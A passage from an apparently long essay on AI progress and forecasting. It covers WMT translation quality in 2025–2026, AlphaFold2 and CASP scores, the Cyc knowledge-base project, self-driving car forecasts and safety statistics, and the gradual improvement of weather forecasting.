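Bar-Hillel was right that translators use knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write that knowledge down for the machine in a universal encyclopedia. Networks absorbed a usable part of it while learning to predict words, and they can draw inferences without storing every possible conclusion. His point about reliability has held up much better. The sentence about the nurses is the kind of rare, simple sentence he had in mind, and a client who can't tolerate such a mistake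 still needs someone to check for it.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

At WMT in 2025, people judged translations in 16 language pairs. Most judges marked errors and then gave each passage a score out of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the pairs, and it matched or beat the human translation in ten. Human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 pairs that included them.

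| Language pair, 2025 | Best machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The human translators were professionals, but their work hadn't been revised the way a published book or a sworn document would be. Beating their translations is an achievement, but it is easier than beating the best human translation available.

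Results vary widely among languages with less training data. Gemini beat the human translation in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, but trailed it by ten points in Icelandic, where Claude 4 scored only 47.8. In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, systems often wrote Swahili instead, and Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai output largely unusable. But the human translation did no better, and the judges barely agreed with one another, so the test was probably flawed too.

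Literary text had the highest scores of any type, which should not reassure novelists. The English sample was two chapters of one amateur story, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty as they had the news and speech. Judges who look for errors can also give full marks to a flat translation. In a small second study of English to Serbian, covering all types of text, an evaluator also marked passages that were exceptionally natural. The human translation had more of these than Gemini did, about 4.2% of its words against 3.5%, even though Gemini made fewer errors. (A middle-ranked system had the most, at 5.7%, along with plenty of grammatical mistakes.)

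*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds the same division in a reanalysis of 2024 systems. Machines were more accurate, humans were more fluent, and the best of each were equal overall. In 2018, Läubli's translators also preferred the human versions for fluency, when accuracy on single sentences was already close.

Humans did better in 2026. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the WMT scores from the published ratings and placed human translation from scratch first among 44 entries. Machine output that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on how they averaged the scores. This doesn't mean that machines got worse, because human translations were available in only six of the 16 language pairs the recalculation covered, including Japanese, Estonian and Icelandic, where humans had already won in 2025. The entries were also rated on different selections of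 text.

### Which uses opened, and when

Machine translation was first useful for getting the gist of a text. Specialists read unedited machine output in the 1960s, and from 1997 anyone could get a rule-based translation free on the web. A reader who only wants to know what a page is about can tolerate many errors, and can look elsewhere if a passage makes no sense.

Unreviewed publication also began early where the language was narrow or mistakes did little harm, and it required neither neural networks nor parity with human translators. From the late 1970s, the rule-based METEO system translated Canadian weather forecasts into French with little human correction. In 2014, eBay introduced statistical translation of its listings for buyers in Latin America. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu (2019) estimated that this raised American exports to the region through eBay by about 11%.

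Post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine output, requires higher-quality translation, because fixing a bad sentence can take longer than translating it from scratch. The Air Force tried post-editing before the systems were good enough. It became routine commercial work as statistical and then neural systems improved, half a century after Bar-Hillel recommended roughly this partnership between translator and machine.

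Machine translation is now spreading to books. In 2025 the British company GlobeScribe offered to translate fiction for $100 per book, per language, and Amazon launched an automatic translation service for self-published authors. Human translators cannot come close to matching the prices or convenience, but the quality remains in dispute. A translator quoted by Languagehat recalls an advertisement that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies". A colleague from Mexico City found the literal Spanish bizarre because rubber ducks don't have the same place in the culture there. The team wrote "toys" instead, while ChatGPT gave the literal version.

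Translators felt these changes well before machines could do their whole job. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, a period that largely predates ChatGPT. Translator employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster, and they estimated that this prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

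Official US figures are less alarming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of translators and interpreters at $59,440 in May 2024 and expected employment to grow by 2% over the following decade. But the wage figure excludes the self-employed, who do much of the written translation and have no employer to protect them when a client offers a lower rate for post-editing.

Hospitals, courts and other places where one wrong word can do serious harm still need a human to review machine translations. Breena Taira and colleagues (2021) used Google Translate to translate emergency-department instructions into seven languages. The translations kept the overall meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. Newer models would probably do better, but a patient who needs the translation can't tell which instructions are mistranslated. A 2024 US health regulation requires a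 qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical documents, so hospitals must still use the human post-editor that Bar-Hillel considered indispensable.

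## Why did protein structure prediction arrive ahead of forecasts?

Researchers could compare chess programs, speech recognisers and translation systems with people. They compare protein structure predictions with laboratory experiments instead, because nobody can work out a protein's shape just by reading its amino acid sequence.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and much of what it does depends on that structure. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but to find the structure they usually have to grow crystals of the protein and scatter X-rays off them, or image frozen molecules with an electron microscope. Finding the structure of a single protein could take years. For about 50 years, biologists had hoped to compute the structure from the sequence instead.

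### A contest with hidden answers

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). They collect proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published, and send out only the sequences. Teams have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions. Because nobody can train on unpublished answers, CASP avoids the problem that inflated speech systems' scores on Switchboard.

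The main metric is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their proper places. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are just under four apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* sets out:

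GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If every amino acid is 3 ångströms out of place, P₁ and P₂ are 0, P₄ and P₈ are 100, and the score is 50. If every one is 1.5 ångströms out, the score is 75.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who has competed in CASP, gives rules of thumb for its scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right overall fold about 50, and predictions with an accurate fold about 70. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are right too. A perfect 100 is very unlikely because experiments have errors of their own. The organisers put the practical limit at about 90, which the best predictions for the easiest proteins had approached in earlier rounds.

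### The stall before 2016

Those easy proteins had close relatives with known structures, which a team could use as templates. For proteins without such templates, most progress came from evolutionary evidence about which amino acids touch in the folded protein. For example, if a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge may destabilize the protein unless the other changes too. Pairs that change together across thousands of related sequences are therefore probably in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain.

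Researchers proposed this in 1994, and CASP started scoring predicted contacts two years later. The table shows the later results. The 2016 figure of 40 is an estimate of the best group's average that *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) gives when discussing a chart by AlQuraishi. The 2018 and 2020 figures describe the best prediction from any group, so they slightly overstate performance.

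| Round | Accuracy of the most confident contact predictions | GDT_TS on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2014 | about 20% | almost flat for most of the period |
| 2016 | just under 50% | about 40 |
| 2018 | about 70% | above 60 |
| 2020 | no further improvement | about 85 |

For 14 years, contact predictions did not improve, although the number of known sequences grew enormously. Better statistics raised their accuracy in 2016, but CASP's organisers judged it still too low to have much effect on the predicted structures. In 2018 neural networks raised contact accuracy again, and some teams began to predict distances between amino acids as well as contacts. Together these changes made the predicted structures much more accurate. In 2020 the structures improved more than in any earlier round of CASP, but contact accuracy did not improve, so a forecaster who tracked contacts would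 have missed the gain.

### What AlphaFold2 did differently

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, ranked first on the hardest proteins with a method similar to those academic groups already used. A neural network predicted the likely distance between each pair of amino acids, and a separate program then adjusted the chain to fit those distances.

For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind replaced its earlier system with one that *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes as entirely different. Earlier methods reduced the related sequences to summary statistics before feeding them to the network. AlphaFold2 works on the sequences directly and uses attention, the mechanism behind neural translation, to pick out the relevant ones. It alternates between the sequences and its current estimate of which amino acids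 are close together. Another part of the network then turns this estimate into positions in space, and the whole system runs several times on its own output. Because one network covers every stage, DeepMind could train all of it to get the final structure right. DeepMind also built in some facts about the geometry of proteins and had the network estimate the error in each amino acid's position.

Protein structure prediction advanced much more through a change of method than through scaling. The public archive held only about 170,000 protein structures to learn from, and AlQuraishi (2018) had pointed out in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the rate of new structures was not increasing. Training used roughly 128 of Google's specialised chips for several weeks, which was a lot for a university but ordinary for a technology company.

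AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. It scored above 70 on 87 of 92 protein sections and above 90 on 58 of them. The assessors also rank groups by adding up how many standard deviations each prediction lies above the average. AlphaFold2's total was 244.0, and the next group's was 90.8. For some proteins, AlphaFold2's prediction was almost perfect while the runner-up's was no better than random. By the assessors' measures, the proteins were the hardest CASP had yet set.

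### Steady progress or a jump?

Leaving aside DeepMind's results, the 2020 round of CASP showed good progress of a familiar kind. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin et al., 2021) found that the second-best method beat the best of 2018. Automatic servers, some of them free for anyone to use, had also caught up with the best results of 2018.

The jump in the best score between 2018 and 2020 was a discontinuity, equal to roughly three years of progress beyond what was expected. AlQuraishi estimated that the 2018 gain was about 1.8 times the recent average. If the best group went from 40 to 58 in that round, as automatic-ally reports, a normal two-year round added about 10 points, or 5 points a year. Between 2018 and 2020 the score on the hardest proteins rose by about 25 points, 15 more than a normal round would have added.

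That is smaller than the four-year jump in chess ratings in 2008, but it is probably an underestimate. The rate of 5 points a year comes from the field's best period, and including the flat years would make the jump much longer. Points near the top of the scale also stand for finer detail than points in the middle. The size of the jump only partly explains why people were so surprised, including AlQuraishi, who had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. The jump also happened to carry the score across the level at which predictions start to compete with experiments, whereas the chess jump came two years after programs had passed the champion.

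### AlQuraishi's forecasts

After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, the mean score on the hardest proteins might reach about 85 in two more rounds, by 2022. The journal version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), changed the estimate to about five years.

His figure comes from averaging the gains from two normal rounds of 10 points and one of 18. The average is just under 13, and two more rounds at that pace would raise the score from 58 to about 83. A bolder forecaster could have assumed that every round would bring 18 points and predicted 76 for 2020. The real figure was about 85, so even the steepest reasonable extrapolation was too low.

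AlQuraishi had attached several warnings to his extrapolation. The trend rested on the last few rounds, the difficulty of the proteins varied, and he saw no real reason for it to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also doubted that DeepMind's first appearance would be a guide to its second, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". The extrapolation therefore depended on researchers continuing to have new ideas at the rate of the previous six years. DeepMind had several at once, and its second entry brought a larger gain than its first.

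He also had a second forecast, about the details, which he never published. In 2020 he recalled having expected most proteins to score above 90 only in the late 2020s, and said he might even have called that level out of reach without simulating the physics. A forecast remembered afterwards is weaker evidence than a published one, but he mentioned this one to correct people who were crediting him with having been right. It is also more pessimistic than his own trend line, which would have passed 90 by 2024. He must have expected the last details to come more slowly than the overall shape, as Bar-Hillel did with the last fifth of translation, but with AlphaFold2 they came together.

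AlQuraishi thought the runner-up's results in 2020 roughly matched what he had expected the field to achieve by 2022. He had judged the academic groups well but misjudged one newcomer, DeepMind. The organisers think the other groups together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but these were split among competing laboratories. Many of the components were also public. AlQuraishi had built one of the first systems that trained a single network to predict structure from sequence, though it performed poorly because it made little use of related sequences. A forecaster in 2019 could have listed most of the components, but would have had trouble guessing that one team would make them all work within a year or so.

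One early sign of AlphaFold's accuracy came before the 2020 round, when CASP groups pooled their predictions for ten proteins of the new coronavirus and used automatic methods to pick out the most reliable. When experimenters later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one selection method had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and only for one of the two proteins. The organisers suspect that methods which look for agreement between groups gave AlphaFold's predictions lower scores because they differed so much from the other groups' predictions.

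### The assumption behind the refinement category

Many people shared AlQuraishi's doubt about physics, and CASP's organisers had built it into the contest. In 2008 they added a refinement category, in which teams start from a decent prediction and try to improve it. The organisers, who knew the evidence best, reasoned that methods that learn from data are ultimately limited in accuracy, so reaching the level of single atoms would require calculating the forces between them.

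By 2020 the refinement methods had stalled. Only four of them improved their starting structures on average, and none improved many more than half of the structures. AlphaFold2's direct predictions were more accurate than any of the refined structures. The CASP organisers wrote that their assumption appeared to be incorrect, and *New prediction categories in CASP15* records that they dropped the refinement category for the following round, along with contact prediction.

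AlphaFold2 used a little physics. After each prediction, a conventional simulation removed small errors such as overlapping atoms, but it hardly moved the structure. The network had not simply learned the forces between atoms. Some of the proteins in the contest hold a zinc atom or a heme, an iron-bearing molecule, and AlphaFold2 predicted the surrounding parts correctly without being told that either was there. A simulation that left them out would have been unlikely to produce the same shape.

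The assumption was fairly accurate for the data-driven methods of 2008, which mostly copied templates. The mistake was to expect every future method that learned from data to do the same.

### Was the problem "solved"?

The organisers announced in 2020 that the problem was solved, at least for single proteins with a definite structure. Some scientists objected that AlphaFold2 needs the sequences of related proteins, while a real protein folds without them. The organisers answered that on the hardest proteins in the contest, accuracy no longer depended on how many related sequences were available. In a larger sample, DeepMind found that the number still mattered when it was below about 30, though many of those predictions were accurate too.

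Other critics said that a solution to "protein folding" ought to explain how the chain folds. One reason is a 1968 argument that a chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by searching, so it must follow a specific path. The organisers call this a fallacy, because the protein's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the right shape. They also point out that scientists have designed many new proteins that fold correctly without designing a path. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting a structure requires knowing the path, but not to people who want to know the path for its own sake, because AlphaFold2 reveals very little about it.

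AlQuraishi instead distinguished five problems that people call protein folding: predicting the structure of a section of a protein, of a whole protein, or of a complex of several proteins; predicting the different shapes one protein can take; and predicting the process of folding. He thought AlphaFold2 had solved the problem for whole proteins and had turned the rest into engineering, except for the folding process and possibly the different shapes. By engineering he meant work that may be very hard, but where experts know what has to be done. Calling the problem solved in this sense was therefore also a forecast about the neighbouring problems, and later rounds of CASP have tested that forecast.

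The word also depends on trusting the experiments, because some of the measured error came from the reference structures, as it had with the Switchboard transcripts. The organisers looked into the lowest scores from 2020 and found that several were doubtful. In one case AlphaFold2's structure fitted the laboratory measurements better than the reference structure did. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, written by a doctoral student who attended the conference, describes a similar case. AlphaFold2 seemed to have misplaced a large loop in a coronavirus protein, until a second experimental structure showed the loop much as predicted.

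### What became possible

Crystallographers benefited at once. They can't work out a structure from the pattern of scattered X-rays alone, and often need an approximate model to start from. Henning Tidow's group had spent about two years on a bacterial membrane protein before solving its structure in hours with AlphaFold2's prediction. Experimenters solved three difficult structures from the 2020 round this way, and in a later test only two of the proteins examined lacked a prediction good enough for this.

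The next use of the predictions needed no experiment. DeepMind and a European laboratory opened a public database of some 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly every protein known to science (Moran, 2026, *For decades, working out the shape of a single protein could cost*). Another system, ESMFold2, has since produced an even larger open atlas (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). These collections are useful partly because AlphaFold's estimates of its own errors are reliable, so a biologist, unlike a patient given a machine translation, can see which parts of a predicted protein are doubtful.

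### What did not follow

Many proteins have to change shape to do their work. One protein in the 2020 round pumps substances out of a cell by opening first to the inside and then to the outside. AlphaFold2's first five predictions for it were almost identical, and it produced the other shape only after its developers withheld most of the related sequences. Predictions of multiple shapes had improved little by 2024. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of ten targets with several distinct shapes, five were partly successful and only one had a previously unseen shape predicted accurately.

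AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that the step from single proteins to complexes would be easier than the step AlphaFold2 had just taken, so complexes are the best test of his forecast. The first results supported him. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reports a 31% gain in accuracy in 2022. DeepMind's system for complexes, run without adjustments as a baseline, ranked 31st, so other groups had found ways to get much better results from it. Then progress slowed. In 2024 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

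The structures of antibodies attached to their targets are especially hard to predict. An antibody and a virus have not evolved together over millions of years, so their sequences contain no paired changes to show where they touch. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, the problem is too few examples. Biologists added only 116 structures of RNA alone to the public archive in 2024, and neural networks still did no better than older methods. In both categories, the most successful groups of 2024 combined neural networks with physics-based programs. The organisers' old assumption about physics was wrong for single proteins, where examples are plentiful, but it may still hold where examples are few.

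The metric can no longer measure much improvement for single proteins, because most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as the experiments allow. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in between. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted each fold correctly.

CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) accordingly concentrated on the weak spots. The organisers told experimenters that a protein AlphaFold3 could handle was probably too easy to submit. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes, by running several prediction systems and choosing among their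 answers. A ranking only compares entrants with each other, however, so a first place doesn't show that the field is still improving.

General-purpose AI has also begun to attempt the task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents could predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

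### Has it produced drugs?

Most drugs are small molecules that lodge in a protein, so drug designers want to know how a molecule will sit there and how tightly it will bind. CASP tested predictions of both in 2024, using data on more than 200 molecules from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia. AlphaFold3's placements had a median error of just over 1 ångström. Computer modellers count an error under 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want an error of 1 ångström or less. Roughly half the placements met that standard. The proteins were also well studied, and accuracy falls sharply on unfamiliar ones.

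Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were poor. The best rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.42 with the measured order, meaning they put a pair of molecules in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave the teams the experimental structures and let them try again, so a lack of accurate structures was not what limited these predictions.

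AlQuraishi had a more basic reason to expect little short-term change in drug discovery. Structures help at an early stage, but most of the cost of a new drug comes later, in working out what the compound does in a living body and whether it is safe. A drug also typically takes more than ten years to develop, so one that began with a structure from the 2021 database would probably still be in trials today. The Tianjin centre's chief scientist told Mao and Yang that the team's models were already helping to screen antibody drugs, but gave no figures. The most reliably measured gains are still in the laboratories that determine structures, where a prediction can replace months or years of work on a single protein.

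## Where did steady progress fail to bring the expected change?

Cyc, a project to give computers common sense, has still not reached the threshold its founder set for it, whereas protein structure prediction reached its threshold sooner than most experts expected. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford University to start Cyc in 1984, and his team spent the next four decades writing down things everybody knows, such as that you have to be awake to eat.

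Lenat agreed with Bar-Hillel that a program needs knowledge of the world to interpret "The box is in the pen". He decided to write the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed as impossible, or at least the part that ordinary encyclopedias leave out.

### Cyc

Cyc stores its knowledge as assertions, statements in formal logic that the program treats as true unless it finds an exception. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the psychologist Gary Marcus, gives an example of its reasoning. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks Cyc whether the person is smiling. Cyc has assertions that a daughter is a child and that people love their children, so it infers that the person loves her. It also has assertions that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something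 significant, and that happy people smile. It answers yes and can show every step of the argument.

Lenat planned to write only some of Cyc's knowledge by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that people learn by connecting new things to what they already know, so a program with enough knowledge could easily learn more. Lenat called supplying this initial knowledge "priming the pump". He expected that, beyond a certain amount of hand-written knowledge, Cyc would start learning by reading, and later by doing its own experiments.

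The 1985 plan for Cyc was to encode the 30,000 articles of a one-volume encyclopedia, and most of the common sense behind them, in about ten years. The table shows how many assertions Cyc had at various dates and what Lenat expected at the time.

| Year | Assertions | Lenat's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | about 1 million, before a large rewrite | Cyc primed by 1995 |
| 1995 | about 1 million | very high hopes for learning and reading within ten years |
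| 2001 | about 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person knows |
| 2015–16 | about 15 million | general knowledge essentially done |
| 2022 | about 30 million | |

In 1991, Lenat put Cyc's break-even point at about 10 million facts. His 1995 paper, *CYC*, described a million assertions as a critical mass. Cyc passed both figures but still did not learn by reading without help. The 2001 forecast required the number of assertions to double every year for six years, but the number took 14 years to grow tenfold.

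According to Liu's *Cyc*, the Cyc project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules. Cycorp, which develops Cyc, puts the cost higher, at hundreds of millions of dollars, including $100 million in the first decade.

The number of assertions in Cyc was a poor measure of its knowledge, as Lenat explained in 1995. His team had written one assertion that most professions are separate, plus about a thousand exceptions such as "Surgeons are doctors." This saved them from writing another million assertions such as "Surgeons are rarely masons." A larger count could mean that Cyc contained more knowledge, or only that the team had used more assertions to express the same knowledge.

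Lenat and colleagues had proposed better tests in their 1985 paper. One was the number of new common-sense concepts the team had to add for each encyclopedia article. That number was then in the dozens, and they expected it to fall to about 0.1 after a few thousand articles. Another was whether other AI programs worked better when connected to Cyc. But they allowed that if the programs didn't, Cyc might not have reached "the knee of the curve" yet, so a bad result could always be used to justify continuing.

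There is some evidence that Cyc's existing knowledge made it a little easier to add more. An assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. People were still doing the work, but Cyc's software could use what was already encoded to suggest generalisations and point out contradictions, which may have lowered the cost. However, many of the later assertions were probably business rules that customers had already written down, which are easier to encode than common sense.

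Money was probably not the main obstacle for Cyc, though the project cost little by the standards of today's AI companies. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Cycorp tried larger teams and generally found that they produced less in total, because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. The project also used 13 times the 150 person-years that the 1985 paper had allowed for encoding the encyclopedia, which was a narrower job.

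Cyc did find commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that searched for patients suitable for clinical studies. Another system, for financial firms, spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other because they had sat next to each other. Lenat later said that 95% of the assertions the clinic's system used were already in Cyc, which suggests that general knowledge can be reused. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who credits Cyc with first showing that this kind of reasoning could cover a significant part of common sense.

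These are real achievements, but Lenat had promised a system that would learn for itself. In 2016 the people selling Cyc were still interviewing experts for each new customer and entering what they said. Language models eventually did learn by reading, but they came from a line of research that Lenat regarded as looking for a free lunch.

### Self-driving cars

The predictions about self-driving cars were just as confident, and they had clearer deadlines.

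| Date | Who | Prediction or aim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His son, old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, would not need one |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service in 2021 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's project | Up to 20,000 new cars in about two years, enough for a million trips a day |
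| April 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) in 2020 |

The changes expected from self-driving cars did not happen on time, although the main public metric, miles driven between interventions, was rising quickly. California required companies to report how often a test driver had to take over from the software. Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between interventions in the 2015 report, and Waymo's averaged about 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020.

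In 2021 Waymo's average distance between interventions fell to about 8,000 miles, while its rival Cruise reported about 42,000, so Cruise ranked higher by this metric. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Companies chose which streets to test on and had some discretion over which interventions to report. The metric also counted a harmless intervention the same as one that prevented a death.

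### Why the last part took so long

*The AI Progress Paradox*, written in 2023, attributes the delay in driverless cars to the order in which developers discover problems. A car has to stay in its lane before its developers can learn much about windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it drives far enough to encounter many fire crews. One Cruise car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. To the essay author's knowledge, nobody had predicted that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

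A simplified example shows why rare events are so costly. Suppose a car fails once every 10,000 miles, and four groups of situations cause equal shares of the failures:

| Kinds of situation in the group | How often each kind occurs |
|---|---|
| 10 | once in 400,000 miles |
| 100 | once in 4 million miles |
| 1,000 | once in 40 million miles |
| 10,000 | once in 400 million miles |

If the software can handle a situation only after meeting it, developers need far more than 40 million miles of driving to deal with the first three groups. The car then still fails once every 40,000 miles, which is only four times better than at the start. Progress is much faster if software that has learned to avoid one obstacle can also avoid others it has never met. Forecasters who extrapolated from ordinary driving were in effect assuming that it would. (A journey is also a long chain of steps in which a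 single bad mistake can be fatal.)

Proving that a car is safe takes a long time too. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out in 2016 how many miles of driving it would take. If a car has r deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than r, its developers need enough death-free miles to bring this probability down to 5%:

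n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

If one death occurs, the first requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the safer cars in about 44, a difference just large enough to rule out chance. Estimates for larger improvements vary with the statistical method. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo for a 50% improvement and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It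 criticises all these models for using a distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few.

Paddock reported in Automotive Fleet that in 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is true of deaths, but Bishop (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Seat belts and airbags would protect passengers in driverless cars too, so fewer crashes should normally mean fewer deaths. The comparison could still mislead if driverless cars had fewer but worse crashes.

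### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. It reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and at least 3,600 in its ten largest fleets combined (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). In October 2026, Waymo added almost 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

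Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's figures reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Even 4 million rides a month nationwide, a figure Herger poses as a question in a headline, would be only about 130,000 a day, far short of the million a day that Waymo had planned for around 2020. Its cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger, which makes each ride more expensive to provide.

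Waymo's safety record is good, at least for injuries. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, though this rests on a handful of crashes. Showing that the cars' death rate is no worse than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles, even if nobody died, and by September 2025 they had covered about 127 million. Waymo therefore expanded before anyone could settle that question, as Kalra and Paddock had warned might be unavoidable. A fleet of 3,600 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover the required distance in about 18 months, while the 100-car test fleet that Kalra and Paddock imagined would have needed more than 12 years.

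Google's engineers were right that there was a threshold, and driverless taxis crossed it, but late. The first public service opened only about a year after Urmson's target, though in one small area, and reaching city scale took several more years. Musk's threshold, a car that can drive itself practically anywhere, is higher, and Waymo's success in selected parts of 14 cities doesn't show that anyone has reached it.

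### Weather forecasting

Early computer forecasters hoped to control the weather as well as predict it. John von Neumann, whose group made the first computer forecasts in 1950, wrote in 1955 that people would intervene in the atmosphere and climate on a large scale within a few decades. That didn't happen, but forecasts kept getting better. In *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet (2015) put the gain at about a day per decade, meaning that a six-day forecast was by then as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

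Numerical weather prediction starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, divided into a grid, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how it will change over the next few minutes. The computer repeats this until it reaches the date of the forecast. Errors in the starting estimate grow along the way. If they double every D days, a forecast that starts with error E₀ remains useful until the error reaches E_max, after

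T = D × log₂(E_max / E₀)

days. With a doubling time of two days, halving the starting error therefore adds only two days. On this simple model, gaining a day per decade means cutting the starting error by about 30% every ten years, so the slow rise in forecast range conceals fairly rapid improvement in observations and models. Small-scale errors grow faster than the formula assumes, and Edward Lorenz concluded in 1969 that they would limit detailed forecasts to roughly two weeks however good the observations became.

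Weather forecasts became useful gradually on the way to that limit, rather than at a single point. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of bad weather is above C/L. A town that can spend $1,000 on salting its roads to prevent $10,000 of damage should do so whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. A farmer whose precaution costs half the possible loss needs a chance above 50%. People also need different amounts of warning, since salting roads takes hours and evacuating a coast takes days. As forecasts improved, they became good enough to guide more of these decisions. In 2012 the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, predicted about a week ahead that Hurricane Sandy would turn towards the American coast. An equally skilful forecast made only a day ahead would have left people too little time to prepare. The practical value of forecasts grew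 large in this way over decades, and someone waiting for a dramatic threshold would have missed it.

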